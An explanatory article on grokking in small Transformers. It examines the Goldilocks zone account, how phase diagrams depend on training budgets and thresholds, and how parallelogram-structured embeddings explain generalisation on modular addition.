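# The Goldilocks Zone Account of Grokking in Transformers

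## What grokking is and what the Goldilocks account claims

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training data early but gives wrong answers to questions outside that data for a long time, then starts to get those right too, without any change to the training. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the effect, in small networks learning arithmetic at OpenAI. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where "grok" means to understand something completely.

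Later in 2022, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, a group of physicists at MIT, proposed in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that the delay depends on the training settings. They argued that a network generalises only within a band of these settings, which they named the "Goldilocks zone". On one side of the band the network only memorises its training data, and on the other it cannot fit even that data. On this account, grokking happens just inside the band, near the side where the network only memorises.

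### Modular addition and the network that learns it

The standard test task is modular addition, which *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) calls the fruit fly of grokking. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. In addition modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, so 50 + 60 gives 110 − 97 = 13.

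There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums, which can be written out in a single table. The experimenter picks part of the table at random as the training set, from which the network learns. The remaining sums form the validation set, which serves only to check whether the network has found the rule. Random guessing gets about one answer in a hundred right. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol instead of digits, with no hint that 51 comes after 50, so the task resembles filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

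The network is usually a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of symbols and combines information from different positions in the sequence. Here the sequence is "50 + 60 =" and the network has to supply the answer, 13. It first looks up each symbol's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the symbol inside the network. The embeddings start out random and change during training. Liu and colleagues use "decoder" to mean the part of the network that turns embeddings into an answer.

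Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer works out the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers a low probability, and then nudges every weight (every adjustable number in the network) in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero on each weight. Most grokking experiments with Transformers use an optimiser called AdamW, which combines the two. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, write its rule as

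$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,\hat m\,/\,(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$$

where the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one, θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of weight decay. The first term shrinks every weight by the same factor. The second follows the data: m̂ is a running average of recent gradients (the slopes of the loss) and v̂ of their squares, so each weight takes steps scaled to its own history, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, common values in this literature, the factor is 0.999, and a weight on which the data exerted no force would lose half its size in about 700 steps. Because η multiplies λ, raising the learning rate also strengthens the pull towards zero. The two settings are not independent, and that is worth remembering when looking at any map with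 one of them on each axis.

A network's weights can keep changing after it answers every training sum correctly. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer scores highest, while the loss also depends on how far ahead it is. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer can therefore still carry some loss, which keeps the weights moving. Weight decay, if used, also moves them.

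### The discovery

The best-known training curve from Power and colleagues is for division modulo 97, with half of the table in the training set. Without zero, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, so it is closer to the running example than it looks. Training accuracy came close to 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

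Power and colleagues made that run extreme to show how late generalisation can begin. They switched off weight decay and allowed up to a million steps, ten times their usual limit. If they had stopped at the usual limit, the run would have looked like plain memorisation.

Ordinary settings give shorter delays. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a two-layer Transformer trained on half the table with a weight decay of 1 groks addition modulo 97 at about 2,900 steps. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a one-layer Transformer on only a fifth of the table, or 1,882 sums. Their five runs reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training set after 2,000 to 4,000 steps and on the validation set after 32,000 to 80,000. The delay is usually measured as the gap between these two points. The runs differed only in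 their random seed, so the grokking time from a single run is not very informative.

The amount of training data probably accounts for much of the difference between those experiments, though they differ in other ways too. Power and colleagues measured its effect on another task, combining permutations of five objects. When the training set held around 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing a further 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, but the time needed to fit the training data did not grow. With a large training set, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together.

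Some of their other results already suggested that the training settings matter. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives they tried, and the learning rate had to be within a range spanning about one order of magnitude. They also showed that the network had ample capacity to memorise, since it still reached 100 per cent training accuracy when they scrambled up to 3,000 of the answers in the training set. They offered only a conjecture about why generalisation came late, which was that noise in training moves the network towards flatter and simpler solutions.

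### The four claims

Why a network with that much room to memorise should ever do anything else is the question from which Liu and colleagues start. Their answer comes apart into four claims:

1. A network generalises when its embeddings take on a structure that fits the task.
2. The training settings decide whether that structure forms.
3. The settings that work form a band, with memorisation on one side and confusion on the other.
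4. Grokking occupies the part of the band next to memorisation.

Modular addition is arithmetic on a circle, and when Liu and colleagues trained a Transformer on addition modulo 53, the structure it learned was a circle formed by its embeddings. Each embedding was a list of 256 numbers, which they projected onto two dimensions. The projection showed no pattern when the network had fitted its training set but could not yet generalise, and it showed a circle once validation accuracy was perfect.

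A simplified model shows how such an arrangement can help a network generalise. The task is ordinary addition, and the decoder receives only the sum of two embeddings. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also give 14 for 5 + 9, even if that sum was not in its training data. The evidence for the Transformer is thinner, since it shows only that structure and generalisation appear at about the same time. Liu and colleagues concede that no projection is sure to reveal a structure that exists, which makes it hard to show that a network generalises *only* when the structure is present.

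Training settings matter because the embeddings and the decoder learn at the same time. A fast decoder can memorise the right answer to every training sum before the random embeddings have become ordered. If the decoder learns more slowly, or weight decay holds it back, the embeddings have time to become ordered. Liu and colleagues describe this as a competition, which the experimenter can influence through the learning rate and weight decay.

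They then ran a grid of settings and sorted the runs by outcome into four phases. In comprehension, training and validation accuracy become high at nearly the same time. In grokking, validation accuracy becomes high much later than training accuracy. In memorisation, only training accuracy becomes high within the steps allowed, and in confusion, neither does. A phase diagram maps these outcomes, with one setting on each axis, and the Goldilocks zone is the region where comprehension or grokking occurs. The borders between phases depend on the chosen accuracy threshold and number of steps.

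The claim about where grokking sits in that region has the least settled scope. The abstract that Liu and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference places grokking closer to memorisation without qualification, while another version limits this to Transformers. Still, the simplified model's phase diagrams do show grokking between comprehension and memorisation. Liu and colleagues concluded from this that grokking appears to be a symptom of badly chosen settings and that better settings should remove it. With enough dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, their Transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

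One can accept the band and reject the explanation in terms of embeddings, and some later work leans that way. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained small Transformers on a 42 × 45 grid of learning rates and weight decays and found phases laid out much as their theory predicts. But their theory uses a different mechanism, in which weight decay leaves a small error after the network has fitted its data, and this error keeps changing what the network has learned. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, also found memorisation, then grokking, then collapse as weight decay rises. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, list the embedding explanation as one of eleven proposed and conclude that no single mechanism fully accounts for grokking. (They use "Goldilocks zone" differently, for a range of total weight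 size in which solutions tend to generalise.) The layout of phases therefore looks somewhat better supported than the original explanation for it.

### Model size was not one of the axes

Liu and colleagues never varied the size of the network, so their experiments cannot support reading the 2022 Goldilocks zone as a range of model sizes between networks too small to learn and networks large enough to memorise. Popular summaries can give that impression because they often include model size among the things that must be just right. Pearce and colleagues list it first, ahead of weight decay and the amount of data, but they were writing about grokking in general and may well be correct.

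The Transformer experiments varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and kept the embeddings at a learning rate of 0.001 with no weight decay. Most of the diagrams for the simplified model have the same two axes, and one plots the embedding learning rate against the decoder learning rate. Further sweeps, all using a decoder with two hidden layers of 200 units each, varied the batch size, the initial spread of the embeddings, and the weight decay on the embeddings.

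The misreading understandably comes from the word "capacity". Liu and colleagues write of lowering the "effective decoder capacity", and they label one corner of their diagrams a fast and capable decoder and another a fast and simple one. In machine learning, a more capable network usually means a bigger one. In these diagrams, "capable" means little weight decay and "simple" means a lot, and both decoders have the same number of weights. Their comparison of the zone to "intelligence from starvation" in Darwinian evolution, where scarce resources favour efficient solutions, probably encourages the same misreading.

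Power and colleagues, who discovered grokking, used the same Transformer in all their experiments, with two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings. Their paper therefore can't show how model size affects grokking, although Manir and Rupa credit it with the finding that larger models do not necessarily grok faster.

A band in weight decay does not imply a band in network size. Both limit what a decoder can represent, but in different ways. A smaller network has fewer weights from the first step, whereas weight decay keeps the same number of weights and shrinks them throughout training, including the long stretch after the network has fitted its training data, when grokking happens. The rate of shrinking also depends on the learning rate, while the number of parameters does not. Evidence for a band in size has to come from experiments that vary the size of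 the network, such as Verma's, whose Transformers range from 0.82 million to 85 million parameters.

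## The four learning phases and where their borders are drawn

Every statement about the Goldilocks zone depends on how an experimenter sorts training runs into phases. For each run, Liu and colleagues recorded the step at which training accuracy first passed 90 per cent and the step at which validation accuracy did. Each run was limited to 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two under 1,000 steps |
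|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Confusion | No | No | Does not apply |

Five invented runs show how these rules work, and what happens to the labels if the budget doubles.

| Run | Training passes 90% at step | Validation passes 90% at step | Label with 100,000 steps | Label with 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
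| A | 800 | 1,500 | Comprehension | Comprehension |
| B | 800 | 40,000 | Grokking | Grokking |
| C | 800 | 120,000 | Memorisation | Grokking |
| D | 49,800 | 50,300 | Comprehension | Comprehension |
| E | 130,000 | 130,400 | Confusion | Comprehension |

Run C fits its training set as early as runs A and B do. The network and its training are the same in both columns, so whether run C counts as memorisation or grokking depends only on how long the experimenter waits.

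Run D is also odd. It takes about 50,000 steps to learn anything much, then gets both sets right almost together. This counts as comprehension because the rule measures only the delay between the two events, although the word suggests quick learning. Run B, which counts as grokking, generalises 10,000 steps sooner. Liu and colleagues treat grokking as a sign of badly chosen settings, yet by their rules an experimenter could get rid of it by slowing down the fit to the training data, without making the network generalise any sooner. They report slow learning of this general kind in their own experiments, where a network with a very slow decoder eventually generalises but takes a long time.

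### How far the borders move

A longer training budget can move a run out of memorisation or confusion but never back into them, because the rules depend on the first time accuracy passes 90 per cent. The Goldilocks zone can therefore expand but not shrink as the budget increases. Under the 2022 rules, even Power and colleagues' million-step grokking run counts as memorisation.

Measurements of how generalisation time depends on the settings give a rough idea of how fast the zone grows. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 configurations of a small network on modular arithmetic and fitted a power law to the time T at which generalisation begins. For a fixed network width and a fixed amount of data, it reads

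$$T \propto \lambda^{-0.64}\,\eta^{-0.50}$$

where λ is again the weight decay and η the learning rate. The border between grokking and memorisation lies where T equals the budget B. Solving for the weight decay gives a border at λ ∝ B^(−1/0.64), so doubling the budget moves it down to about a third of its old value. The same calculation for the learning rate moves the border down to a quarter. Going from 100,000 steps to the million that Power and colleagues allowed would shift it by a factor of about 36 in weight decay and 100 in learning rate.

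These figures are only a rough guide. Kataria's networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are made of fully connected layers and lack a Transformer's attention mechanism, and the power law accounts for about 73 per cent of the variation in T. The law must also fail somewhere, because it predicts that a network with zero weight decay never generalises, yet Power and colleagues' million-step run did so without weight decay. Still, the border moves by a factor of three when the budget doubles, so it is hard to read as a fixed property of the network.

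A run counts as grokking rather than comprehension if it takes more than 1,000 steps to generalise after fitting its training set. This fixed limit causes a less obvious problem, because learning rate is one of the axes of the diagrams. If a run fits its training set at step 500 and generalises at step 1,400, the gap is 900 steps and the run counts as comprehension. If a lower learning rate made the same learning three times slower, those steps would become 1,500 and 4,200, and the gap of 2,700 steps would make the run count as grokking. Real networks don't slow down so evenly, but part of the border between the two phases may come from the fixed limit alone.

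The accuracy threshold is also coarse on the smallest tasks. For the addition of numbers from 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues counted 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one sum, which gives 55 sums, and kept 10 of them for validation. Accuracy on ten sums moves in steps of 10 percentage points, so a network must get all ten right to score above 90 per cent. A network that got nine right and stayed there would count as memorising.

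### Whether memorisation lasts

If run C was on its way to generalising all along, the same may be true of every run in the memorisation region. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* when they needed examples of networks that do not grok. They write that grokking is easy to identify but its absence is very hard to define, because nobody can train a network for an infinite number of steps.

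They settled on a practical rule. From a large number of runs they fitted a curve for the generalisation step as a function of r, the share of the table in the training set:

$$t(r) = a\,r^{-\gamma} + b$$

If a run with other settings had still not generalised 1,000 steps after the predicted time, they could stop it and treat it as a failure. The rule saves a lot of computing, but the prediction depends only on the amount of data. Weight decay and learning rate also change the generalisation time, by a lot if Kataria is right, so the rule would tend to misclassify slow runs as failures.

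Notsawo and colleagues also looked for an early sign of grokking that would make long training runs unnecessary. In a sweep of learning rates and weight decays, the settings whose training loss oscillated strongly in the first 400 steps were broadly those with high validation accuracy at 10,000 steps. These oscillations may help find runs that grok soon, but they can't identify runs that never grok, because they predict accuracy only at 10,000 steps, a tenth of the 2022 limit.

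The most direct check on the 2022 diagrams is a replication by Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*. They reimplemented all the experiments and consulted the original code, which Liu and colleagues sent them, only for details. They needed the code because the 2022 paper did not state the simplified model's activation function or the batch size for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues had also produced grokking on MNIST and drawn a phase diagram for it.

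Shabalin and colleagues reproduced the original diagrams for the simplified model, which is good evidence that the four regions do not depend on one group's code. Their MNIST network also behaved similarly to the original, but they argued that the region the original diagram marks as memorisation is in fact grokking with an even longer delay. They also swept a wider range of settings and found a further area of memorisation that the original diagram did not cover. They concluded that the 2022 findings about the MNIST phases are incomplete.

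In the replication, one memorisation region disappeared and another appeared. It is not known whether the new region would also turn into grokking given enough steps, and compute time is one reason such questions stay open. A run of 100,000 steps took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The replication used 125 hours, enough for about 250 runs of that length or 25 runs of a million steps.

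Shabalin and colleagues also examined whether the phases stay consistent when the data and initial weights change, and they proposed smooth phase diagrams, which they considered easier to read. Near a border, the random seed can determine which phase a run is assigned to. With a limit of 50,000 steps, the fastest of Manir and Rupa's five runs with identical settings would count as grokking and the slowest as memorisation, so a diagram with one run at each point could show either phase.

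Some networks do seem to remain in the memorisation phase. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports on a Transformer trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million iterations. Its accuracy levelled off near 98 per cent on the kinds of problem it had seen, but stayed at zero throughout on held-out problems with the pair (5, 7). The paper describes memorisation in this case as a stable attractor that time and training alone did not overcome, and contrasts this with the Goldilocks zone. This was a single run, though, and the test differed somewhat from the usual grokking experiment, which removes sums at random from the whole table, so the network sees every number in many combinations close to the missing ones. Generalising to one particular withheld pair may well be harder.

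There are theoretical reasons to think that memorisation can be permanent. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), the training data determine the shape of a landscape, and training moves the weights towards one of its peaks. For some data distributions the peaks are solutions that generalise, and for others the highest peak is a solution that memorises. For distributions in between, both kinds of peak can exist. The paper's experiments on addition modulo 23, 71 and 127, averaged over 15 seeds, show a transition between the two outcomes. A network that has settled on a memorising peak would stay there even with more training.

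*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a linear network that learns a noisy task and therefore cannot memorise its training sample. With sparse data, its training error still levelled off for a while, with test error well above it, before both fell abruptly. During the plateau the network had learned only one of the two patterns in the data, until random noise in the training pushed it out of this state. The state was metastable, meaning that it was stable against small disturbances but did not last. A run that stops on such a plateau is in a real state and has also stopped too early. It is unclear how far this applies to Transformers, which can memorise easily, unlike this network.

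The 2022 label therefore probably covers both runs that would generalise later and runs that never would, and the two look alike in accuracy curves that end at 100,000 steps. Too little data can cause permanent memorisation, and Liu and colleagues' theory predicts this below a critical data size. But a data shortage can hardly explain the memorisation region in their own addition diagrams. The theory puts the critical size at about 40 per cent of the sums, and the training set there held 45 of the 55, or 82 per cent, which was enough to determine the structure. Either the decoder prevented the structure from forming, as the account claims, or the structure was forming too slowly for the training budget.

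### Other ways to draw the borders

In 2026, Tian and colleagues repeated the sweep of learning rate and weight decay, keeping the names of the four phases but changing the criteria. They require 95 per cent accuracy instead of 90, measured at the end of training. If a run ends with both training and validation accuracy high, they classify it by its validation accuracy when training accuracy reached 95 per cent, rather than by a step count. The run counts as comprehension if validation accuracy was at least 50 per cent at that point, and as grokking otherwise.

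This solves the problem with slow learning rates, because stretching a whole run leaves the two accuracies at that moment unchanged. But the two schemes can classify the same run differently. Suppose a network gets 60 per cent of the validation set right when it fits the training set, then needs another 40,000 steps to reach 95 per cent. Tian and colleagues would call this comprehension, while Liu and colleagues would call it grokking. Run A could be classified the opposite way. If its validation accuracy is still at 30 per cent when it fits the training set, it is grokking under the 2026 criteria, but comprehension under Liu and colleagues' criteria because it generalises only 700 steps later. The numbers of grokking cells in the two diagrams are therefore not comparable.

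The training budget also affects these diagrams. Tian and colleagues used tables of increasing size and cut the number of passes through the training set from 150,000 for the smallest to 2,000 for the largest. A pass through a larger table takes more steps, but the total still fell from 150,000 steps to about 62,000. A smaller budget should produce more memorisation, but they found less of it as the tables grew, so the budget can't explain that trend. The spread of confusion at the largest sizes is less certain, because some of those networks may have run out of training time.

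They also took two shortcuts that affect how the borders look. All runs on the same table started from the same weights and used the same random seed, so the diagrams are tidy but don't show how far a border would move with another seed. After two successive values of weight decay gave confusion, they marked all higher values as confusion without training networks at those values.

Notsawo and colleagues plotted validation accuracy at 10,000 steps in their own map instead of assigning phase labels. This removes the thresholds, but the map still depends on the training budget. Removing both seems to require a theory that predicts where a run will end up.

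### Runs that generalise and then collapse

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found that a run that has generalised can later stop generalising, a possibility not considered so far. They repeated two standard grokking experiments, an MLP on 1,000 MNIST images and a small Transformer on modular addition, and continued the training for up to 10 million steps, a hundred times the 2022 budget.

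In the MNIST run without weight decay, training accuracy levelled off somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy began to rise steeply after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around a million, and then fell while training accuracy stayed perfect. The Transformer went through the same sequence. In the plotted MNIST run, test accuracy ended at about 50 per cent, whereas guessing among ten digits would give 10 per cent, so Prakash and Martin's description of the fall as a collapse back to chance is too strong for that run. With a weight decay of 0.01, the MNIST network lost very little test accuracy.

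Suppose that run B, which generalised at step 40,000, collapses in this way at step 3 million. It would still count as grokking under the 2022 rules, because validation accuracy passed 90 per cent within the budget. The criteria of Tian and colleagues use final accuracy, so the run counts as memorisation if the experimenter stops at 20,000 steps, grokking at 100,000, and memorisation again at 10 million.

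"Memorisation" would be a poor name for the later phase as well, because the network's state then differs from its state before it generalised. Prakash and Martin randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which should destroy any structure, and compared the eigenvalues with those of a random matrix. Eigenvalues far outside the random range, which they call correlation traps, point to a few abnormal weights or a shifted average. The MNIST network had none at 100,000 steps or at a million. At 10 million, its first layer had an average of 7.5, though the number varied widely between runs. The strongest pattern in that layer also changed, from noise before generalisation to a smooth ring at the peak and then to a shape like a figure 8, as if the network had become tuned to particular training images.

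However, correlation traps can also appear without much loss of test accuracy, as in the MNIST network with weight decay, which developed about two in its first layer. The number of traps plausibly increases with the severity of the collapse, but evidence from only two kinds of network is limited.

Training accuracy can also change late in a run. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi and colleagues (2024) scrambled a fraction ξ of the training answers. With regularisation, such as weight decay, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training and validation sets while also memorising the wrong answers. It later unlearned the wrong answers, and training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 100(1 − ξ) per cent. If one training answer in ten is wrong, the network ends with 90 per cent training accuracy and can still answer the validation set correctly. This result fits none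 of the four phases in the 2026 criteria, which do not cover low training accuracy with high validation accuracy, but it still counts as grokking under the 2022 rules.

Papers on grokking use the word "phase" in different senses. For Liu and colleagues, a phase is a label for a whole run, whereas Notsawo and colleagues divide a single run into phases, and Prakash and Martin call the late collapse a third "phase" of grokking. "Anti-grokking" is more confusing, because two papers from 2026 use it for different things. Prakash and Martin use it for the collapse of a network that had already generalised. Tian and colleagues use it for runs in which delayed generalisation never arrives, which they produced by always keeping a + b and b + a on the same side of the split between training and validation. Under the 2022 rules, Tian and colleagues' anti-grokking runs would count as memorisation, and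 Prakash and Martin's would count as grokking, given a long enough budget.

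## Structured embeddings as the source of generalisation

Liu and colleagues look to the structure of a network's embeddings to explain why it can answer sums that were missing from its training set, since the phase labels only describe how a run turned out. They use their simplified model of addition to work out how much data this structure needs and how long it takes to form.

### The simplified model

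The model learns to add whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. With E_i as the embedding of the number i and a small MLP as the decoder, it computes

$$(i,j)\;\mapsto\;\mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j)$$

In one version the decoder must output a fixed random vector Y for each possible sum, and in another it must pick the right class. In both, the target for a sum of 14 is unrelated to the targets for 13 and 15, so the decoder can't infer a missing target from those for nearby sums.

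The embeddings that the model adds are arbitrary vectors, random at the start, so adding them doesn't build in the answer. Adding embeddings and decoding the sum can also represent any other operation whose result doesn't depend on the order of its two inputs. For example, it can represent multiplication of positive numbers if each embedding is a logarithm and the decoder computes an exponential.

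Real Transformers seem to do something similar. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed networks trained on addition modulo 59, including two Transformers that an earlier team had published. They grouped neurons that respond at the same frequency and examined the signals reaching each group. In the Transformers, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the signals filled a disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. A network that received the two embeddings side by side produced a doughnut shape instead, so not every network adds the two points.

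### How a parallelogram answers an unseen sum

Four numbers (i, j, m, n) form a parallelogram when

$$\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j=\mathbf{E}_m+\mathbf{E}_n$$

The line from E_i to E_j and the line from E_m to E_n share a midpoint, so they are the diagonals of a parallelogram. In experiments, the sums E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n only need to agree within a small tolerance.

Suppose that i + j = m + n, that these four numbers form a parallelogram, and that the network has fitted (m, n) exactly but has never seen (i, j). The proof that it answers (i, j) correctly has two steps:

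1. The decoder receives the same input for both pairs, so Dec(E_i + E_j) = Dec(E_m + E_n).
2. The network has fitted (m, n), so this output is the target for m + n, which is also the target for i + j.

Liu and colleagues explain why parallelograms form by considering an ideal model that fits its training set exactly and whose decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. If two training pairs have the same sum, the decoder must give the same output for both, so its two inputs must be the same. The embeddings of the two pairs must therefore form a parallelogram.

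The argument depends mostly on that second condition. A decoder that memorises sends many scattered points to the same answer, so the definition of the ideal model rules out memorisation. The argument therefore shows how the data would constrain a network that couldn't memorise, but not whether a real network behaves that way.

### The case of four numbers

The numbers 0 to 3 form ten pairs, and only three sums come from more than one pair. Each of these sums gives one possible parallelogram.

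| Sum | Pairs | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0,2) and (1,1) | E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ |
| 3 | (0,3) and (1,2) | E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂ |
| 4 | (1,3) and (2,2) | E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂ |

Suppose the training set is (0,2), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2). For an ideal model, the equation for sum 2 puts E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂, and the equation for sum 4 puts E₂ halfway between E₁ and E₃. The steps from each number to the next are then all equal, and the embeddings lie on a line:

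$$\mathbf{E}_k=\mathbf{a}+k\,\mathbf{b}$$

The equation for sum 3 also holds, although neither of its pairs is in the training set, because it follows from adding the other two equations and cancelling. Removing any one of the four training pairs removes one of those two equations. Without (2,2), for example, E₀, E₁ and E₂ are still evenly spaced, but E₃ can be anywhere.

At this point the model still can't answer 1 + 2. The decoder receives the same input for 1 + 2 as for 0 + 3, but it has no target for either. Once (0,3) joins the training set, the model gets 1 + 2 right without having seen it. The parallelogram lets the model reuse an answer for another pair with the same sum, but only if it has learned that answer from one of the pairs. This doesn't help with 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 or 3 + 3, each of which is the only pair with its sum.

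Liu and colleagues write that a unique linear structure would result in perfect generalisation, but that holds only if the training set also contains at least one pair for every sum. In an addition table for the numbers 0 to 9, for example, the ten pairs that add up to 8 or 9 are enough to put every embedding on a line. For each k from 0 to 8, the pair (k + 1, 8 − k) adds up to 9 and the pair (k, 8 − k) adds up to 8, so subtracting one from the other gives the same step from E_k to E_{k+1}. A model trained on those ten pairs alone would have perfect structure but would not generalise, because it has targets for only two sums and every pair that produces them is already in the training set.

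In its own example with the numbers 0 to 5, the paper counts eight training pairs out of 21 as enough to determine the line. The list of eight contains (2,4) twice, so seven pairs are enough.

### Measuring the structure

The representation quality index, or RQI, is the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings actually form:

$$\mathrm{RQI}=\frac{\text{parallelograms present in the embeddings}}{\text{parallelograms possible for the full table}}$$

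For the numbers 0 to 3, embeddings evenly spaced along a line form all three possible parallelograms and score 3/3 = 1. Embeddings that satisfy only the equation for sum 2 form one of the three and score 1/3. For the numbers 0 to 9, there are 70 possible parallelograms. Random embeddings score close to zero.

A network can generalise well without a perfect RQI. Liu and colleagues show two models that learned to add the numbers 0 to 10 with two-dimensional embeddings, both of which fitted their training sets. The model that generalised had an RQI of 0.6 and a validation accuracy of 90 per cent, compared with 0.0 and 10 per cent for the model that memorised.

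The parallelograms also give a predicted accuracy, which is the share of pairs in the full table that are either in the training set or linked to a training pair by a parallelogram. For the numbers 0 to 9 with one-dimensional embeddings, this prediction agreed well with the measured accuracy over many random seeds. The calculation uses the embeddings from the end of training, so it is a prediction only in a limited sense. Still, the agreement shows that parallelograms account for nearly all the generalisation in that model.

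### How fast the structure forms

To predict the structure rather than measure it afterwards, Liu and colleagues used an effective theory, a method from physics that replaces a complicated system with a simpler one that behaves similarly. They treated the embeddings as particles that attract each other.

The attraction comes from the decoder. Suppose the decoder is linear, Dec(x) = Ax + b, and two inputs have the same target. Training moves both inputs so that their outputs approach this target, which brings the inputs closer together, much as a spring would. If the decoder itself learns extremely slowly, the stiffness of the spring stays constant. Averaging the energy of these springs over all parallelograms in the training set gives, up to a constant factor,

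$$\ell_0=\frac{1}{|P_0(D)|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P_0(D)}\left|\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j-\mathbf{E}_m-\mathbf{E}_n\right|^2$$

where P₀(D) is the set of parallelograms whose two pairs are both in the training set D.

On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which every embedding shrinks to zero. The effective loss avoids it by dividing by the total size of the embeddings:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\ell_0}{Z_0},\qquad Z_0=\sum_k|\mathbf{E}_k|^2$$

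Doubling every embedding multiplies both ℓ₀ and Z₀ by four, so the effective loss doesn't change. The loss has no slope in the direction that scales all embeddings together, and gradient descent follows the slope, so Z₀ stays constant and embeddings that start with some spread can't collapse. The sum of the embeddings also stays constant if it starts at zero. The published proof leaves out this condition, but it holds in the theory because the average is subtracted from the embeddings.

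For one-dimensional embeddings, collected in a list R, the dynamics are linear:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{R}}{dt}=-\mathbf{H}\mathbf{R}$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. (The exact gradient has another term, but it rescales all embeddings equally to keep Z₀ fixed, so it doesn't affect their relative positions.) The equation's solution is a sum of independent patterns of displacement, the eigenvectors of H, and each pattern decays as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue.

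Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting every embedding by the same amount or widening the spacing evenly keeps every equation true. These two patterns persist and together make up the line. All other patterns distort the line, and the slowest to fade has the third eigenvalue, λ₃, which Liu and colleagues call the grokking rate. This distortion shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time of 1/λ₃, or 1/(λ₃η) training steps at an embedding learning rate of η. If λ₃ is zero, some distortion never fades and the training set doesn't determine a line.

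Suppose, for example, that there are four numbers, the training pairs are (0,2), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2), and the embeddings are scaled so that Z₀ = 4. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.5. With η = 0.001, the slowest distortion to decay takes 2,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. It displaces 0 and 3 one way and 1 and 2 the other, so it is exactly the mismatch between E₀ + E₃ and E₁ + E₂. The equality of these two sums, which 1 + 2 depends on, is therefore the last part of the structure to form.

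Adding (0,3) to the training set provides the missing target but doesn't make the structure form faster, because no other training pair sums to 3. If (1,2) is added as well, the equation for sum 3 acts directly on the slow distortion, which raises λ₃ to 1 and halves the time the structure takes to form. This is how the theory explains why Power and colleagues found that more training data shortens the delay.

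Liu and colleagues compared these dynamics with trained networks for the numbers 0 to 9. In both, the ten embeddings became evenly spaced after about 3/(λ₃η) steps, when the slowest distortion should have shrunk to 5 per cent of its initial size. Training sets with a larger λ₃ also reached an RQI of 0.95 sooner. They describe the agreement as qualitative. They give the grokking time as roughly 1/(λ₃η) in the text but plot a line at half that value. The theory supports the scaling with 1/λ₃ better than any particular number of steps.

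### The 40 per cent threshold

The same equations give a critical data size. Liu and colleagues drew random training sets from the 55 pairs for the numbers 0 to 9 and calculated how often sets of each size determine a unique line. The probability of a unique line rises sharply at around 40 per cent of the table, or 22 pairs.

A rough count gives the same figure. Ten one-dimensional embeddings have ten unknowns, and shifting and stretching the embeddings accounts for two, so a line requires eight independent equations. If k training pairs have the same sum, they supply k − 1 equations. A random set of 22 pairs covers between 13 and 14 of the 19 possible sums on average, which leaves just over eight equations, whereas 21 pairs leave slightly fewer than eight. Some equations may be redundant, so a line becomes realistically possible at about 22 pairs, but many sets of that size will still have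 too few independent equations.

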